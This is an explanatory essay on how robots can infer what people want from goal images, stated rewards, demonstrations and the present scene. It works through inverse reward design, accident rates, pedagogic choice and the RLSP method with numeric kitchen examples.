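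In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked participants to design a separate reward for each of several environments, then inferred a single true reward from the whole set. On average, this took 51.4% less time than designing one reward for all the environments at once, and it led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Regret is how much less true reward a plan gets than the best plan. In the grid-map study, the 30 participants could see the route that the robot was supposed to take. The inference can therefore work well with rewards from real people, at least when they know exactly what behaviour they are aiming for.

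### Putting a photograph in place of the reward

No published work appears to apply inverse reward design directly to goal images, but several projects contain parts of the idea. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) treats a person's behaviour as an indication of what they intend, rather than as an attempt to carry it out. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) infers an agent's goals from a snapshot of a scene.

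The most closely related work is probably *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (2025). A user demonstrates a task once, for example by moving a cup, and a program computes the differences between the scenes before and after. It then asks the user questions to determine what the goal is and how much it may vary. A kitchen robot would need the same list of differences, but could estimate the probability that the person wants each one before deciding whether to ask anything.

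The extension to photographs that follows is therefore a proposal, not a tested method. Each part of inverse reward design has a counterpart in the kitchen:

| Inverse reward design | Goal image |
|---|---|
| The reward Alice wrote | The photograph |
| The reward that expresses what she wants | What the person wants from the kitchen |
| The training environment | The kitchen when the person took the photograph |
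| The behaviour her reward produces there | The arrangement in the photograph |
| Other rewards she could have written | Other photographs the person could have supplied (the choice set) |
| The test environment | The kitchen now |

A photograph is easier to interpret than a stated reward in one respect. To interpret a reward, the robot has to plan to find out what behaviour it leads to, then do the same for every alternative reward. A photograph already shows the result, so the robot can compare it with another photograph without planning.

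It also helps to consider the state of the kitchen when the person took the photograph, which is the counterpart to the training environment. Suppose they took it last week, after somebody had thrown away the only newspaper in the house, an old one. Today's newspaper is half read. The person's wishes may not have changed, since they like old newspapers thrown away and unfinished ones kept. But the photographed kitchen contained no unfinished newspaper, just as Alice's training map contained no lava, so the bare counter is very weak evidence about what to do with one.

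A photograph, like a stated reward, can identify an option the person likes without showing how they rank the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She writes a reward that subtracts 1 for each dollar and 5 for each stop, but nothing for flying overnight. The program correctly picks a $7 non-stop flight, but later, when the available flights change, it buys a cheap overnight flight that she would have turned down. Inverse reward design would infer from her reward that the $7 flight was the best on the original list, but not how Alice ranks the others. Likewise, a photograph of the kitchen shows an arrangement the person liked, but not whether they would have liked it less with the newspaper still on the counter.

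The two cases differ most in how much of the evidence the person chose. Alice wrote down every weight herself, but the person with the camera probably arranged the mug and took the rest of the kitchen as it was. The original formula handles this badly. Suppose there are only two possible photographs, one with a particular change and one without it, and the change is worth $u$ to the person. The formula gives

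$$P(\text{the change appears} \mid u) = \frac{e^{\beta u}}{e^{\beta u} + 1}$$

For someone who doesn't care either way, $u = 0$ and the probability is one half, whatever the value of $\beta$. That might be reasonable for a weight that Alice doesn't care about, since she could write anything. But in a kitchen, the probability of a change that nobody cares about depends on the change. People take newspapers off counters all the time, whether or not they are planning a photograph, while a mug that normally stands on the counter seldom ends up on the shelf by chance.

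The observation model for photographs therefore needs an accident rate for each difference, which is the probability that the difference appears even though the person didn't mean to ask for it.

### The kitchen with numbers

Let $p$ be the prior probability that the person wants a change, $s$ the probability that a wanted change appears in the photograph, and $a$ the accident rate. When the change does appear, Bayes' rule gives

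$$P(\text{wanted} \mid \text{appears}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,a}$$

The following numbers are invented. A wanted change appears with probability $s = 0.95$, which leaves a little room for mistakes, such as forgetting to put the mug away before taking the picture. The "Strength of evidence" column gives $s/a$, which is how many times more likely the difference is to appear if the person wants it than if they don't.

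| Difference | Prior | Accident rate | Strength of evidence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the shelf | 0.30 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 0.80 |
| Newspaper gone | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Vase 10 cm to the left | 0.05 | 0.30 | 3.2 | 0.14 |
| Lamp on | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.01 |

Suppose 1,000 people with this kitchen each hand over a photograph. Of the 300 who want the mug on the shelf, 285 supply a picture that shows it there. The other 700 don't want it moved, but 70 of them supply such a picture anyway. So 80% of the 355 people whose photographs show the mug on the shelf want it there. Of the 100 people who want the newspaper gone, 95 supply a picture without it, but so do 720 of the 900 who don't. Because the newspaper is so often missing for other reasons, its absence only raises the probability that the person wants it gone from 10% to 12%.

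None of these figures depends on how much of the picture a difference fills, so the lamp no longer ranks above the mug. The probability that the person wants the lamp lit is about 1%, because lit lamps are common in photographs whatever the person wants.

The moved vase is slightly more likely to be a wanted change than the missing newspaper, although its prior is half as high. Vases move less often than newspapers go missing, so the photograph is stronger evidence that the vase's move was wanted. Both changes are still much more likely to be incidental than wanted.

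Objects that look the same in both scenes also provide evidence. Suppose the robot starts with a 5% probability that the person wants the glass moved, and the glass has the same accident rate as the mug. The photograph shows the glass where it is now. Someone who wanted it moved would supply this picture only 5% of the time, while someone who didn't would supply it 90% of the time. The probability that the person wants it moved therefore falls to about 0.3%. A literal planner would also leave the glass alone, but this robot has an estimate of what the person wants, which it can weigh against other considerations.

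If the four differences are independent, the robot can multiply their probabilities to get the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations. The most likely, at 60%, is that the person wants only the mug moved. The literal reading, in which the person wants all four changes, has a probability of about 1 in 7,000.

"Not wanted" covers both people who wouldn't mind the change and people who would object to it. Suppose that 60% of people wouldn't mind if the newspaper were removed and 30% would object. If nobody checks the photograph for newspapers, the accident rate is 0.8 for both groups, and the chance that this person would object stays at about 29%. If people who would object usually notice the bare counter and take another picture, their rate might be only 0.2. The chance of an objection then falls to about 9%, while the chance that the person wants the newspaper gone rises only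 from 12% to 15%. So the photograph can be some evidence that the person wouldn't object to a change, even when it gives little reason to make it.

### What the accident rate does

The accident rate determines how far the photograph can shift the robot's beliefs from its priors. The table below varies the accident rate and keeps the priors and the value of 0.95 fixed.

| Accident rate | Mug | Newspaper | Vase | Lamp |
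|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

In the bottom row, each change is just as likely to appear by accident as by design, so the posteriors equal the priors. In the top row, where the accident rate is 1%, the robot should be fairly confident that the person wants the newspaper gone and the vase moved. This is close to the literal reading, which assumes that almost nothing gets into a photograph by accident and would be appropriate if somebody had staged the scene with great care.

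The row for 0.50 shows the result of using the original formula unchanged, which gives every unwanted difference a probability of 0.50. The mug's probability then falls below one half, so the robot would judge the one change the person wanted as more likely unwanted than wanted. It would also rank the newspaper above the vase.

How low the accident rate has to be depends on the prior. A change is more likely wanted than not when

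$$a < \frac{s\,p}{1-p}$$

For the mug, this means any rate below about 0.41, so the robot can be quite wrong about the rate and still reach the right conclusion. The limit is about 0.11 for the newspaper, 0.05 for the vase and just under 0.01 for the lamp. To conclude that the person probably wants the lamp on, the robot would have to be sure that lamps are almost never on by accident.

A robot could estimate some of these rates by watching the kitchen. If the lamp is on in 90% of views taken when nobody has asked for anything, 0.9 is a reasonable starting point for its accident rate. This is a better use of the recordings than finding out which objects the arm can move, because it measures how often a difference arises without anyone asking for it. The estimate still assumes that the goal photograph resembles an ordinary view of the kitchen except for the wanted changes.

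Goal images that come from an image editor need different accident rates. The editor receives a picture of the current scene and an instruction, so any change that the instruction doesn't call for is an accident. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* reports that strong general-purpose editors make such changes and sometimes invent objects. The paper's automatic evaluator includes separate checks for objects that have moved, disappeared or appeared without reason, and its scores agreed with human judgements 91.7% of the time on 278 examples. Researchers could use counts from these checks to estimate accident rates for each editor and type of object, although the evaluator's purpose is to explain why some goal images work better than others.

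Some systems already treat generated images with similar caution, but don't quantify it. *PROVE* (2026), which evaluates whether mobile robots have completed their tasks, uses a generated goal image to make a list of success conditions more precise, for example by adding that an object must be fully inside a container. Its prompt includes a warning that the image shows one possible outcome and may contain artifacts. The model therefore has a reason to discount odd details, but no guidance on how much to discount them and no indication that some deserve more suspicion than others.

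### When the differences are linked

Treating the four differences as independent keeps the arithmetic simple, but wishes are often related. Someone who wants the mug put away may want the whole counter tidied, and so want the newspaper gone too. The next table compares the independent prior with one in which a general wish to tidy up makes the two changes more likely to be wanted together. In both, the chance of wanting the mug moved is 0.30 and the chance of wanting the newspaper gone is 0.10.

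| What the person wants | Prior if independent | Prior if linked | Posterior if independent | Posterior if linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both changes | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Only the mug moved | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Only the newspaper gone | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Neither | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

With the link, the probability that the person wants the newspaper gone rises from 12% to 28%, although the accident rates and the photograph are the same. The probability that they want the mug on the shelf barely changes, from 80% to 81%. Most of what the robot learns about the newspaper comes from the mug. The mug on the shelf is strong evidence that the person wants it there, and under the linked prior 30% of people who want that also want the newspaper gone, up from 10%.

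This helps if the person wants a tidy counter, but it can also spread a mistake to other objects. A robot that has seen many people clear their counters completely may assume too readily that this person wants the same, and will then take every put-away mug as evidence that they want the newspaper removed too.

Accidents can also be linked, which tends to weaken the evidence. Someone else may have tidied the kitchen shortly before the photograph, which would explain both the mug and the newspaper without any wish by the photographer. Suppose that, when the person wants neither change, every photograph showing the mug on the shelf also lacks the newspaper. If the wishes are independent, the probability that the person wants the mug on the shelf then falls from 80% to 77%. The effect is small here because the newspaper is usually missing anyway. It would be larger for two differences that are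 each rare but have a common cause, because a robot that treated them as separate accidents would greatly underestimate the chance of seeing both without a wish.

The independent calculation misses a simpler link between the changes. It gives a probability of about 15% that the person wants none of the four, but people don't usually give a robot a goal image unless they want something done. If the robot rules that possibility out and rescales the rest, the mug rises from 80% to 94%, while the newspaper rises only to 14%, the vase to 17% and the lamp to just over 1%. The mug gains the most because it is one of the wanted changes in most of the remaining combinations. This correction is valid only if the list of differences is complete. If the person wanted the mug washed and a photograph can't show that it is clean, the robot will wrongly attribute the request to a change it can see.

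A wish can also be more or less general than the change that reveals it. The person may want this mug on the shelf, any clean mug on the shelf, or simply nothing left near the edge of the counter, and all of these fit the photograph. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) notes that most methods of inferring goals consider a fixed list of candidates or simple symbolic goals. It instead represents a person's intent as a short computer program, which can include conditions such as the order of steps or limits on where objects may go. A kitchen robot that considered such programs could represent the wish to tidy up directly. That wish would explain the link between the mug and the newspaper, so the prior would not need a special entry for it.

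### More than one photograph

The same calculation can combine several photographs. Ratner and colleagues treat each stated reward as independent of the others once the true reward is known, so their posterior multiplies the probabilities:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i)$$

Suppose the person supplies two photographs from different weeks, and both show the mug on the shelf and no newspaper. In the independent version of the kitchen, the probability that the person wants the mug on the shelf rises from 80% to 97%. The probability that they want the newspaper gone rises only from 12% to 14%, because it would probably be missing from the second photograph even if they didn't care about it. If the second photograph instead shows a newspaper on the counter, that probability drops to about 3%. The robot therefore learns more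 from a second photograph with the newspaper than from one without it.

*Combined Task and Action Learning from Human Demonstrations for Mobile Manipulation Applications* (2019) applied a related principle to robots learning how a teacher wanted objects arranged. It compared the final arrangements from several demonstrations and gave more weight to the spatial relations that varied least. This works well when the incidental details change between demonstrations. But a clock that hangs in the same place in every picture is just as consistent as the mug, so we can't separate wishes from permanent features of the room by consistency alone. An accident rate lets us separate them, since the clock would be there whatever the person wanted.

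Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the accidents are independent too. Two photographs taken seconds apart share nearly all their accidents, such as a missing newspaper or a lamp that is on. If a robot treated 20 frames of a short video as 20 separate observations, it would raise the newspaper's evidence ratio of 1.19 to the 20th power and conclude that the person wants the newspaper gone with a probability of about 78%. But the video contains hardly more evidence about the newspaper than a single frame.

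## How the image was made and what could have been shown instead

What a robot can conclude from a photograph also depends on where the photograph came from. The person might have found the kitchen picture on their phone, staged it this morning, saved it from a website or made it by typing a request into an image editor. The same pixels could support different conclusions about the vase, depending on which of these happened.

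### Four origins of one picture

Suppose the goal image is an old snapshot. Nobody arranged the kitchen for the robot, and the person only picked the snapshot, presumably because it shows the mug on the shelf. The bare counter, the vase's position and the lit lamp are how the kitchen happened to look that day. Someone who now wants the vase on the left is hardly more likely to own such a snapshot than someone who doesn't, unless they have always kept it there. In the earlier calculation, a wanted change then appears about as often as an unwanted one, so the probability that the person wants the vase moved drops from 14% back to the prior of 5%.

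If the person staged the scene this morning, the changes they made just before taking the picture are mostly deliberate. But some may only have helped them set up or take the picture. They might have pushed the vase aside to reach the shelf, or switched on the lamp to get a sharper image. Anything that has changed since the picture, such as the arrival of today's newspaper, is not evidence of what they want. A robot that saw the counter before the staging should therefore compare the photograph with that earlier view as well as with the present one.

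The picture might also come from the advertisement through which the person found the flat. An estate agent deliberately arranged almost everything in it, but agents clear away newspapers and turn on lamps whatever the next tenant prefers, so the accident rates for the missing newspapers and the lit lamps are close to 1. The person chose the picture for something in it, probably the general look of the kitchen or the mug on the shelf. If the picture showed somebody else's kitchen, the robot would also have to work out which of the person's objects correspond to those in the picture, and a 10 cm shift in an object's position would mean almost nothing.

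If the person made the image with an image editor, only the mug's new position comes from the instruction they typed. The editor worked from a photograph of the counter as it is now, so nobody can have tidied the newspaper away since, and the editor probably removed it by mistake.

### What else the person could have supplied

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide a formalism that covers all of these cases. They treat many kinds of human behaviour as a choice that is approximately the best one for the person. To interpret the choice, a robot needs to know the choice set $\mathcal{C}$, which contains the options the person had, and a grounding function $\psi$, which gives the robot behaviour that each option stands for. The probability that a person with reward $r$ picks option $c^*$ is then

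$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

where $\xi$ is a course of robot behaviour and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

Switching a robot off shows why both parts are needed. The person can press the off button, which corresponds to the robot staying where it is for the rest of the time available, or do nothing, which corresponds to the robot carrying on with its plan. If the person presses the button, a robot that knows this can infer that they preferred it to stay still rather than continue. Inverse reward design fits the same pattern, and its choice set is the rewards Alice could have written.

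For a goal image, the choice set contains the pictures the person could have supplied, and $\psi$ gives the arrangement they expect the robot to produce from each one. Someone who expects the robot to copy everything in the picture has a reason to check it for newspapers, while someone who expects the robot to follow only the general idea does not. The same picture is therefore better evidence of what the person wants when it comes from the first person.

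The vase shows how much the choice set can change the conclusion. The figures are again invented. Suppose 5% of people want the vase 10 cm to the left, 80% don't care and 15% would object. Having it there is worth $u = 3$, $0$ and $-3$ to them respectively, and $\beta = 1$. The person has a photograph with the vase on the left. They can use it as it is, or spend an effort $k$ on a version that leaves the vase alone, either by cropping it out or by editing it back to its present place. The probability that they use the original is

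$$P(\text{use it} \mid u) = \frac{e^{u}}{e^{u} + e^{-k}}$$

The last row of the table reverses the situation. The person starts with a picture of the vase where it is now, and moving it in the picture takes effort.

| What the person could have done | Wants it moved | Doesn't care | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because only one photograph existed | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| Changed the picture with some effort ($k = 3$) | 6% | 86% | 8% |
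| Changed the picture at no cost ($k = 0$) | 10% | 88% | 2% |
| Left the vase alone, but made the effort to move it | 39% | 60% | 1% |

If only one photograph was available, everyone supplies the same picture and the robot learns nothing about the vase. If the person could have cropped or edited it without any effort, the picture is much stronger evidence, but mainly that they don't object to where the vase is. The rise from 5% to 10% in the first column may even be too large, because the formula assumes that people who don't care edit the picture half the time, when most of them would probably leave it alone. Only in the last row is the vase's position good evidence that the person wants it there, because someone indifferent would have had no reason to make the effort.

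A robot usually has to guess which other images the person could have shown. Jeon and colleagues warn that if it guesses wrongly, it may infer the wrong reward. Suppose the robot assumes that the person could easily have edited the picture, but the person doesn't know how. The robot will put the chance of an objection at 2% when it should be 15%. Similarly, if the person chose the picture from a website, the robot may treat thousands of other pictures as rejected when the person looked at only three.

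The person could also have used words. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of feedback type a meta-choice and suggest that robots learn from it too. Someone who only wants a mug moved can say so in a few words, so choosing a photograph might hint that they care about details that are hard to describe. But it might only mean that they doubted the robot would know which mug they meant. *Show or Tell?* offers some support for the second explanation. When people played a cooperative teaching game, differences in what teacher and learner perceived hurt language more than demonstrations, and demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

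### When a generative model draws the picture

If the robot already has the instruction and the photograph that went into an image editor, the edited picture can't tell it anything more about this particular person. The editor had no other information about them, so it would have been equally likely to produce the same picture whatever their unstated wishes:

$$P(\text{picture} \mid \text{instruction}, \text{scene}, \text{wish}) = P(\text{picture} \mid \text{instruction}, \text{scene})$$

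The picture can still be useful, because the editor has learned from many images how such tasks usually turn out, and the robot may lack that general knowledge. The picture is more a way to improve the robot's priors than evidence about the person.

*PROVE* uses a generated goal image to refine its success conditions for a robot's task. It prompts an image editor to make the changes that the instruction requires and to preserve the camera views and unrelated parts of the scene. The vision-language model that writes the conditions can list at most four, and its prompt rules out requirements that an image might suggest but the task doesn't imply, such as perfect centring or moving the robot's arm away. The model isn't given the generated image when it later checks the conditions against real camera frames.

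The researchers tested several versions on 6,500 human-judged attempts at simulated kitchen tasks. The four versions below all used the instruction and a view of the initial scene.

| Use of the generated image | Agreement with people | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.89% | 18.01% | 7.81% |
| Only to refine the conditions | 96.83% | 5.84% | 1.22% |
| To refine the conditions and check the result | 90.42% | 13.26% | 6.91% |
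| Only to check the result | 83.26% | 13.95% | 18.77% |

The image helps a good deal in writing the conditions, for example by showing how an object should rest on a surface, but using it again during checking undoes most of that benefit. *PROVE* suggests that the model then penalises valid outcomes that differ from the picture and attends less to the real frames. The rise in rejected successes fits the first explanation. But the share of accepted failures also more than doubled, which overly strict matching wouldn't cause, so reduced attention to the real frames probably contributes too.

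These results concern judging finished attempts. *PROVE* doesn't choose a robot's actions. A planner that used the same generated image in its goal cost would still favor actions that reproduce the image editor's mistakes.

A generated picture becomes evidence of what a person wants if they look at it and can ask for another. Accepting it is then like using a photograph they could easily have changed. How much their acceptance reveals depends on what they checked. Someone who asked for a mug on the shelf will probably check the mug but may not check the rest of the picture.

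### Choosing a picture so that the robot will understand

So far, the person has picked whichever picture leads to the result they like best. A helpful person might also consider what the robot will conclude from the picture. Researchers call such a choice pedagogic, and they call an interpretation pragmatic if it takes this choice into account.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, build on a standard model of teaching by example. A teacher who wants to convey an idea $h$ picks example $d$ with probability

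$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) = \frac{P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{d'} P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d')^{\alpha}}$$

where $d'$ runs over the available examples and a higher $\alpha$ means that the teacher more reliably picks the most informative one. To teach someone what even numbers are, you could write 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. Both lists are correct, but a learner who sees the first may think you mean only the number 2.

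Suppose the robot in the kitchen knows that the person wants the mug on the shelf and gives a 10% chance that they also want the newspaper gone. The person has two photographs of the mug on the shelf, one with a newspaper on the counter and one without. Someone who wants the newspaper gone supplies the photograph without it 95% of the time, while someone who doesn't care supplies each photograph half the time. Receiving the photograph without the newspaper then raises the probability that the person wants it gone from 10% to 17%.

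Now suppose the person is teaching. They pick a picture using the formula with $\alpha = 3$, imagining a learner who initially considers both wishes equally likely. Someone who only wants the mug moved will supply the bare counter 5% of the time, because the learner would infer from it that they want more than that. If the robot accounts for this, the same picture raises the probability that the person wants the newspaper gone to 68%.

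People adjust their behaviour when they are teaching. In one experiment, Ho and colleagues asked 59 people to move to one of three goals on a grid. Those who also had to show a partner which goal it was took the more revealing route in 1.82 out of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to get there. In another experiment, with 58 people, some colours of tile were safe and stepping on others lost them points. People who were showing a partner which colours were safe went out of their way to cross safe tiles, and they returned to squares they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those who weren't teaching. A standard learning algorithm that didn't account for teaching still learned the tile values better from the people who were teaching.

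*The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* reports that the conclusions learners draw from a set of examples also depend heavily on how they think somebody selected them. In a follow-up to the tile experiment, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, showed the recorded routes to new participants, telling some that the demonstrator was trying to communicate and telling the others nothing. Watching real teaching multiplied the odds of a correct judgement about a tile by about 1.5. Being told to expect communication multiplied them by only 1.14, yet it increased people's confidence about as much as real teaching did. A robot that expects teaching could become overconfident in the same way.

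Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, tested the idea on artificial teachers and learners that moved three coloured blocks. Like a goal image, an arrangement of the blocks can be ambiguous because it can satisfy several goals at once. During training, some teachers received an extra reward whenever their goal could be inferred from their behaviour. When two goals were easy to confuse, these teachers gave ambiguous demonstrations 9% of the time, compared with 64% for teachers trained without the extra reward.

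With 100 demonstrations per goal, ordinary learners correctly inferred 30.9% of ordinary teachers' goals. Teachers who tried to be informative raised this to 49.6%. Training the learners to make their own goals recognisable raised it to 61.3% even when the teacher wasn't trying to be informative, and combining the two changes raised it to 69.2%. The training made learners better at inferring goals in general, but they had no model of the teacher, so these results don't show that a learner can safely assume it is being taught.

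### Expecting teaching from someone who isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for a robot to assume that a person is teaching when they aren't, or to assume that they aren't when they are. In their example, a robot watches a person to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone who isn't teaching may take the grass or the pavement, but a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that expects teaching and sees the person on the pavement will conclude that the grass is off limits, even if the person just happened to go that way.

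They call a robot that expects no teaching "literal", but it still treats behaviour as evidence, unlike a planner that copies a goal image. Write $R_0$ for this robot and $R_1$ for one that expects teaching. Milli and Dragan prove that the four possible pairs of robot and person rank as follows by how well they do on average, from best to worst, though neighbours in the list may tie:

1. $R_1$ with a person who is teaching
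2. $R_0$ with a person who is teaching
3. $R_0$ with a person who isn't teaching
4. $R_1$ with a person who isn't teaching

The proof has three steps. $R_1$ is the best possible response to a teacher, so no other robot does better with one. Teaching is meant to help $R_0$, so $R_0$ does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching. $R_0$ is the best possible response to someone who isn't teaching, so $R_1$ can't do better with that person. Expecting teaching from someone who isn't teaching is therefore never better than failing to expect it from a teacher, as long as the robot responds optimally to the person it assumes and teaching doesn't make things worse for $R_0$.

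The two kitchen photographs show how large the gap can be. The table gives the percentage of people for whom the robot's best guess about the newspaper is right, whichever picture they supply.

| | Robot expects no teaching | Robot expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Person is teaching | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| Person is not teaching | 90.0% | 54.5% |

The robot that expects no teaching always guesses that the newspaper can stay, which is right for 90% of people. The robot that expects teaching is right about 5 percentage points more often if the person is teaching, but more than 35 points less often if they aren't, because half the people who don't care about the newspaper happen to supply the picture without it.

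Milli and Dragan also tried both robots on the recorded routes from the tile experiment. As the proof predicts, using the robot built to learn from teachers with people who weren't teaching gave significantly worse results than the opposite mistake. More surprisingly, that robot did slightly worse than the other even with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. One reason may be that people vary. The model of someone who isn't teaching was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who only had to do the task, but the model of a teacher was the better fit for only 70.0% of those told to teach. In simulations, this variation lowered the robot's accuracy to 90%, which isn't enough to explain the whole result, so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways too.

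As a compromise, the robot could remain unsure whether the person is teaching. If it puts the chance at 70%, the bare counter in the kitchen example raises the probability that the person wants the newspaper gone to 37% instead of 68%. The robot would have to be about 87% sure that it was being taught before this wish became more likely than not. Ho and colleagues simulated an observer that infers both the reward and whether the demonstrator is trying to inform it, and it detected the difference between people who were teaching and people who weren't. But when Milli and Dragan gave their robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted the teachers' behaviour much better, its guesses about the reward didn't improve. They prove more generally that a model can predict behaviour more accurately and still be worse for inferring what people want.

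All of this evidence comes from movements on grids and simulated blocks, and people may choose photographs differently. Still, a robot that receives a picture without knowing how it was made has little reason to assume that someone chose it to teach the robot something. Milli and Dragan suggest building simpler robots that people find easier to teach. A person who can predict what the robot will do with a picture of a bare counter is better able to notice that the newspaper is missing and take another picture.

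## What the present scene says about preferences

The robot has both the photograph and its own view of the kitchen as it is now. So far, the calculations have used that view only to list how the kitchen differs from the photograph. But the person who lives here has cooked next to the vase for months without breaking it.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argued that people have already partly arranged the places they live in to suit themselves, so a robot can learn their preferences from a place before anyone gives it a task. In their example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. The robot can see that the vase is still intact even though Alice has been walking around the room. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now. People often forget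 to state such preferences because their surroundings already satisfy them.

### Working backwards from one scene

Shah and colleagues called their method Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The robot considers everything Alice might have done before it arrived and looks for preferences that would make the room it sees a likely result. As in inverse reward design, a reward is a list of weights, here called $\theta$, on features such as the number of broken vases, and Alice is more likely to choose better options.

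If the robot had watched Alice, it could work out how likely each of her actions was under a given $\theta$. It sees only the state $s_0$ in which she left the room, so it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end there:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{s_{-T},\,a_{-T},\,\dots,\,s_{-1},\,a_{-1}} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

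Here $s_{-T}$ is the state $T$ steps earlier, $\pi_t$ is the probability that Alice takes action $a_t$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the probability that this action leads to the next state.

Suppose there are two equally short routes across the room, one of which goes through the vase, and Alice has crossed five times. If she doesn't care about the vase, she is equally likely to take either route each time, and the vase has a 1 in 32 chance of surviving all five crossings. If she cares, she always goes round it and it always survives. An intact vase is therefore 32 times as likely if she cares about it. A carpet looks the same whether or not she walked on it, so the robot learns almost nothing about her preferences from it.

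To find the best $\theta$, the algorithm starts with a guess. For each history that ends in the observed state, it works out how to change $\theta$ to make that history more likely. It then updates $\theta$ using the average of these changes, giving more weight to more probable histories, and repeats. This produces a single estimate. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples from the whole posterior, but it was slower and noisier, and they didn't test it further.

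The last step adds the inferred reward to the task that Alice stated:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ is the stated reward and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with two penalties that protect the scene without inferring what anyone wants. A deviation penalty applies to every departure from the features of the starting scene, in effect treating that scene as a literal goal image. A reachability penalty, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies when the robot makes states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase incurs a large reachability penalty because no later action can restore it, while moving a vase incurs little or no penalty if the robot can move it back.

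The tests used small grid worlds. The researchers wrote the features by hand and gave the algorithm an exact model of how the world works, along with the world's state before Alice acted. In the table, "Stated task" refers to a robot that only follows its instructions.

| Test | Stated task | Deviation penalty | Reachability penalty | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
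| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full task stated | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, half the task stated | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Distant vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot penalized for deviations from the original scene breaks the train immediately to keep it in one place, because the penalty applies whenever the train's position changes. RLSP gives the train's position no weight, because no preference about it would help explain the scene.

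In the apple test, the robot is given no task. The basket holds two apples and was empty before Alice acted. A robot using RLSP infers that she wants apples in the basket and continues picking them. Neither penalty could make a robot do this, since a penalty only discourages it from changing things.

The battery example shows why it matters who caused a change. The train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery every ten steps. The train is running, and one of the two spare batteries is gone. Both penalties treat using the last battery as damage. RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run, and it delivers the battery even when the stated task mentions only the purple door. It also infers that she dislikes spare batteries, because that would explain the scene almost equally well.

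RLSP fails with the distant vase because Alice's route never took her near it. The vase would be intact whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm gives it a weight near zero. The robot's own route does pass the vase, and the robot walks through it. The inference is correct given the evidence, but the robot lacks a prior belief that people dislike broken vases, and the experiments used only a general-purpose prior on the weights.

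Oddly, the robot avoids the distant vase when it has less information about the past. When Shah and colleagues told it only that Alice could have started anywhere, it considered histories in which her shortest route ran through the vase, so the intact vase was again evidence that she wanted it unbroken. The robot still passed the other tests, though the weights it inferred were mostly weaker. With the apples, for example, it had to allow for histories in which the basket already held one or two.

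The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, almost any preference fits what it sees. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has stayed intact for longer is better evidence of care. But it gets worse at inferring tasks. For example, if it assumes Alice took 100 steps to collect two apples, it will conclude that she didn't want apples very much.

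### Why the inferred reward alone favours doing nothing

RLSP infers a reward that would have led Alice to produce the present scene, so that reward usually gives the scene the highest score. A robot that starts in the scene and follows only this reward will usually do nothing if it has that option. The apples example is an exception because the scene shows a job in progress.

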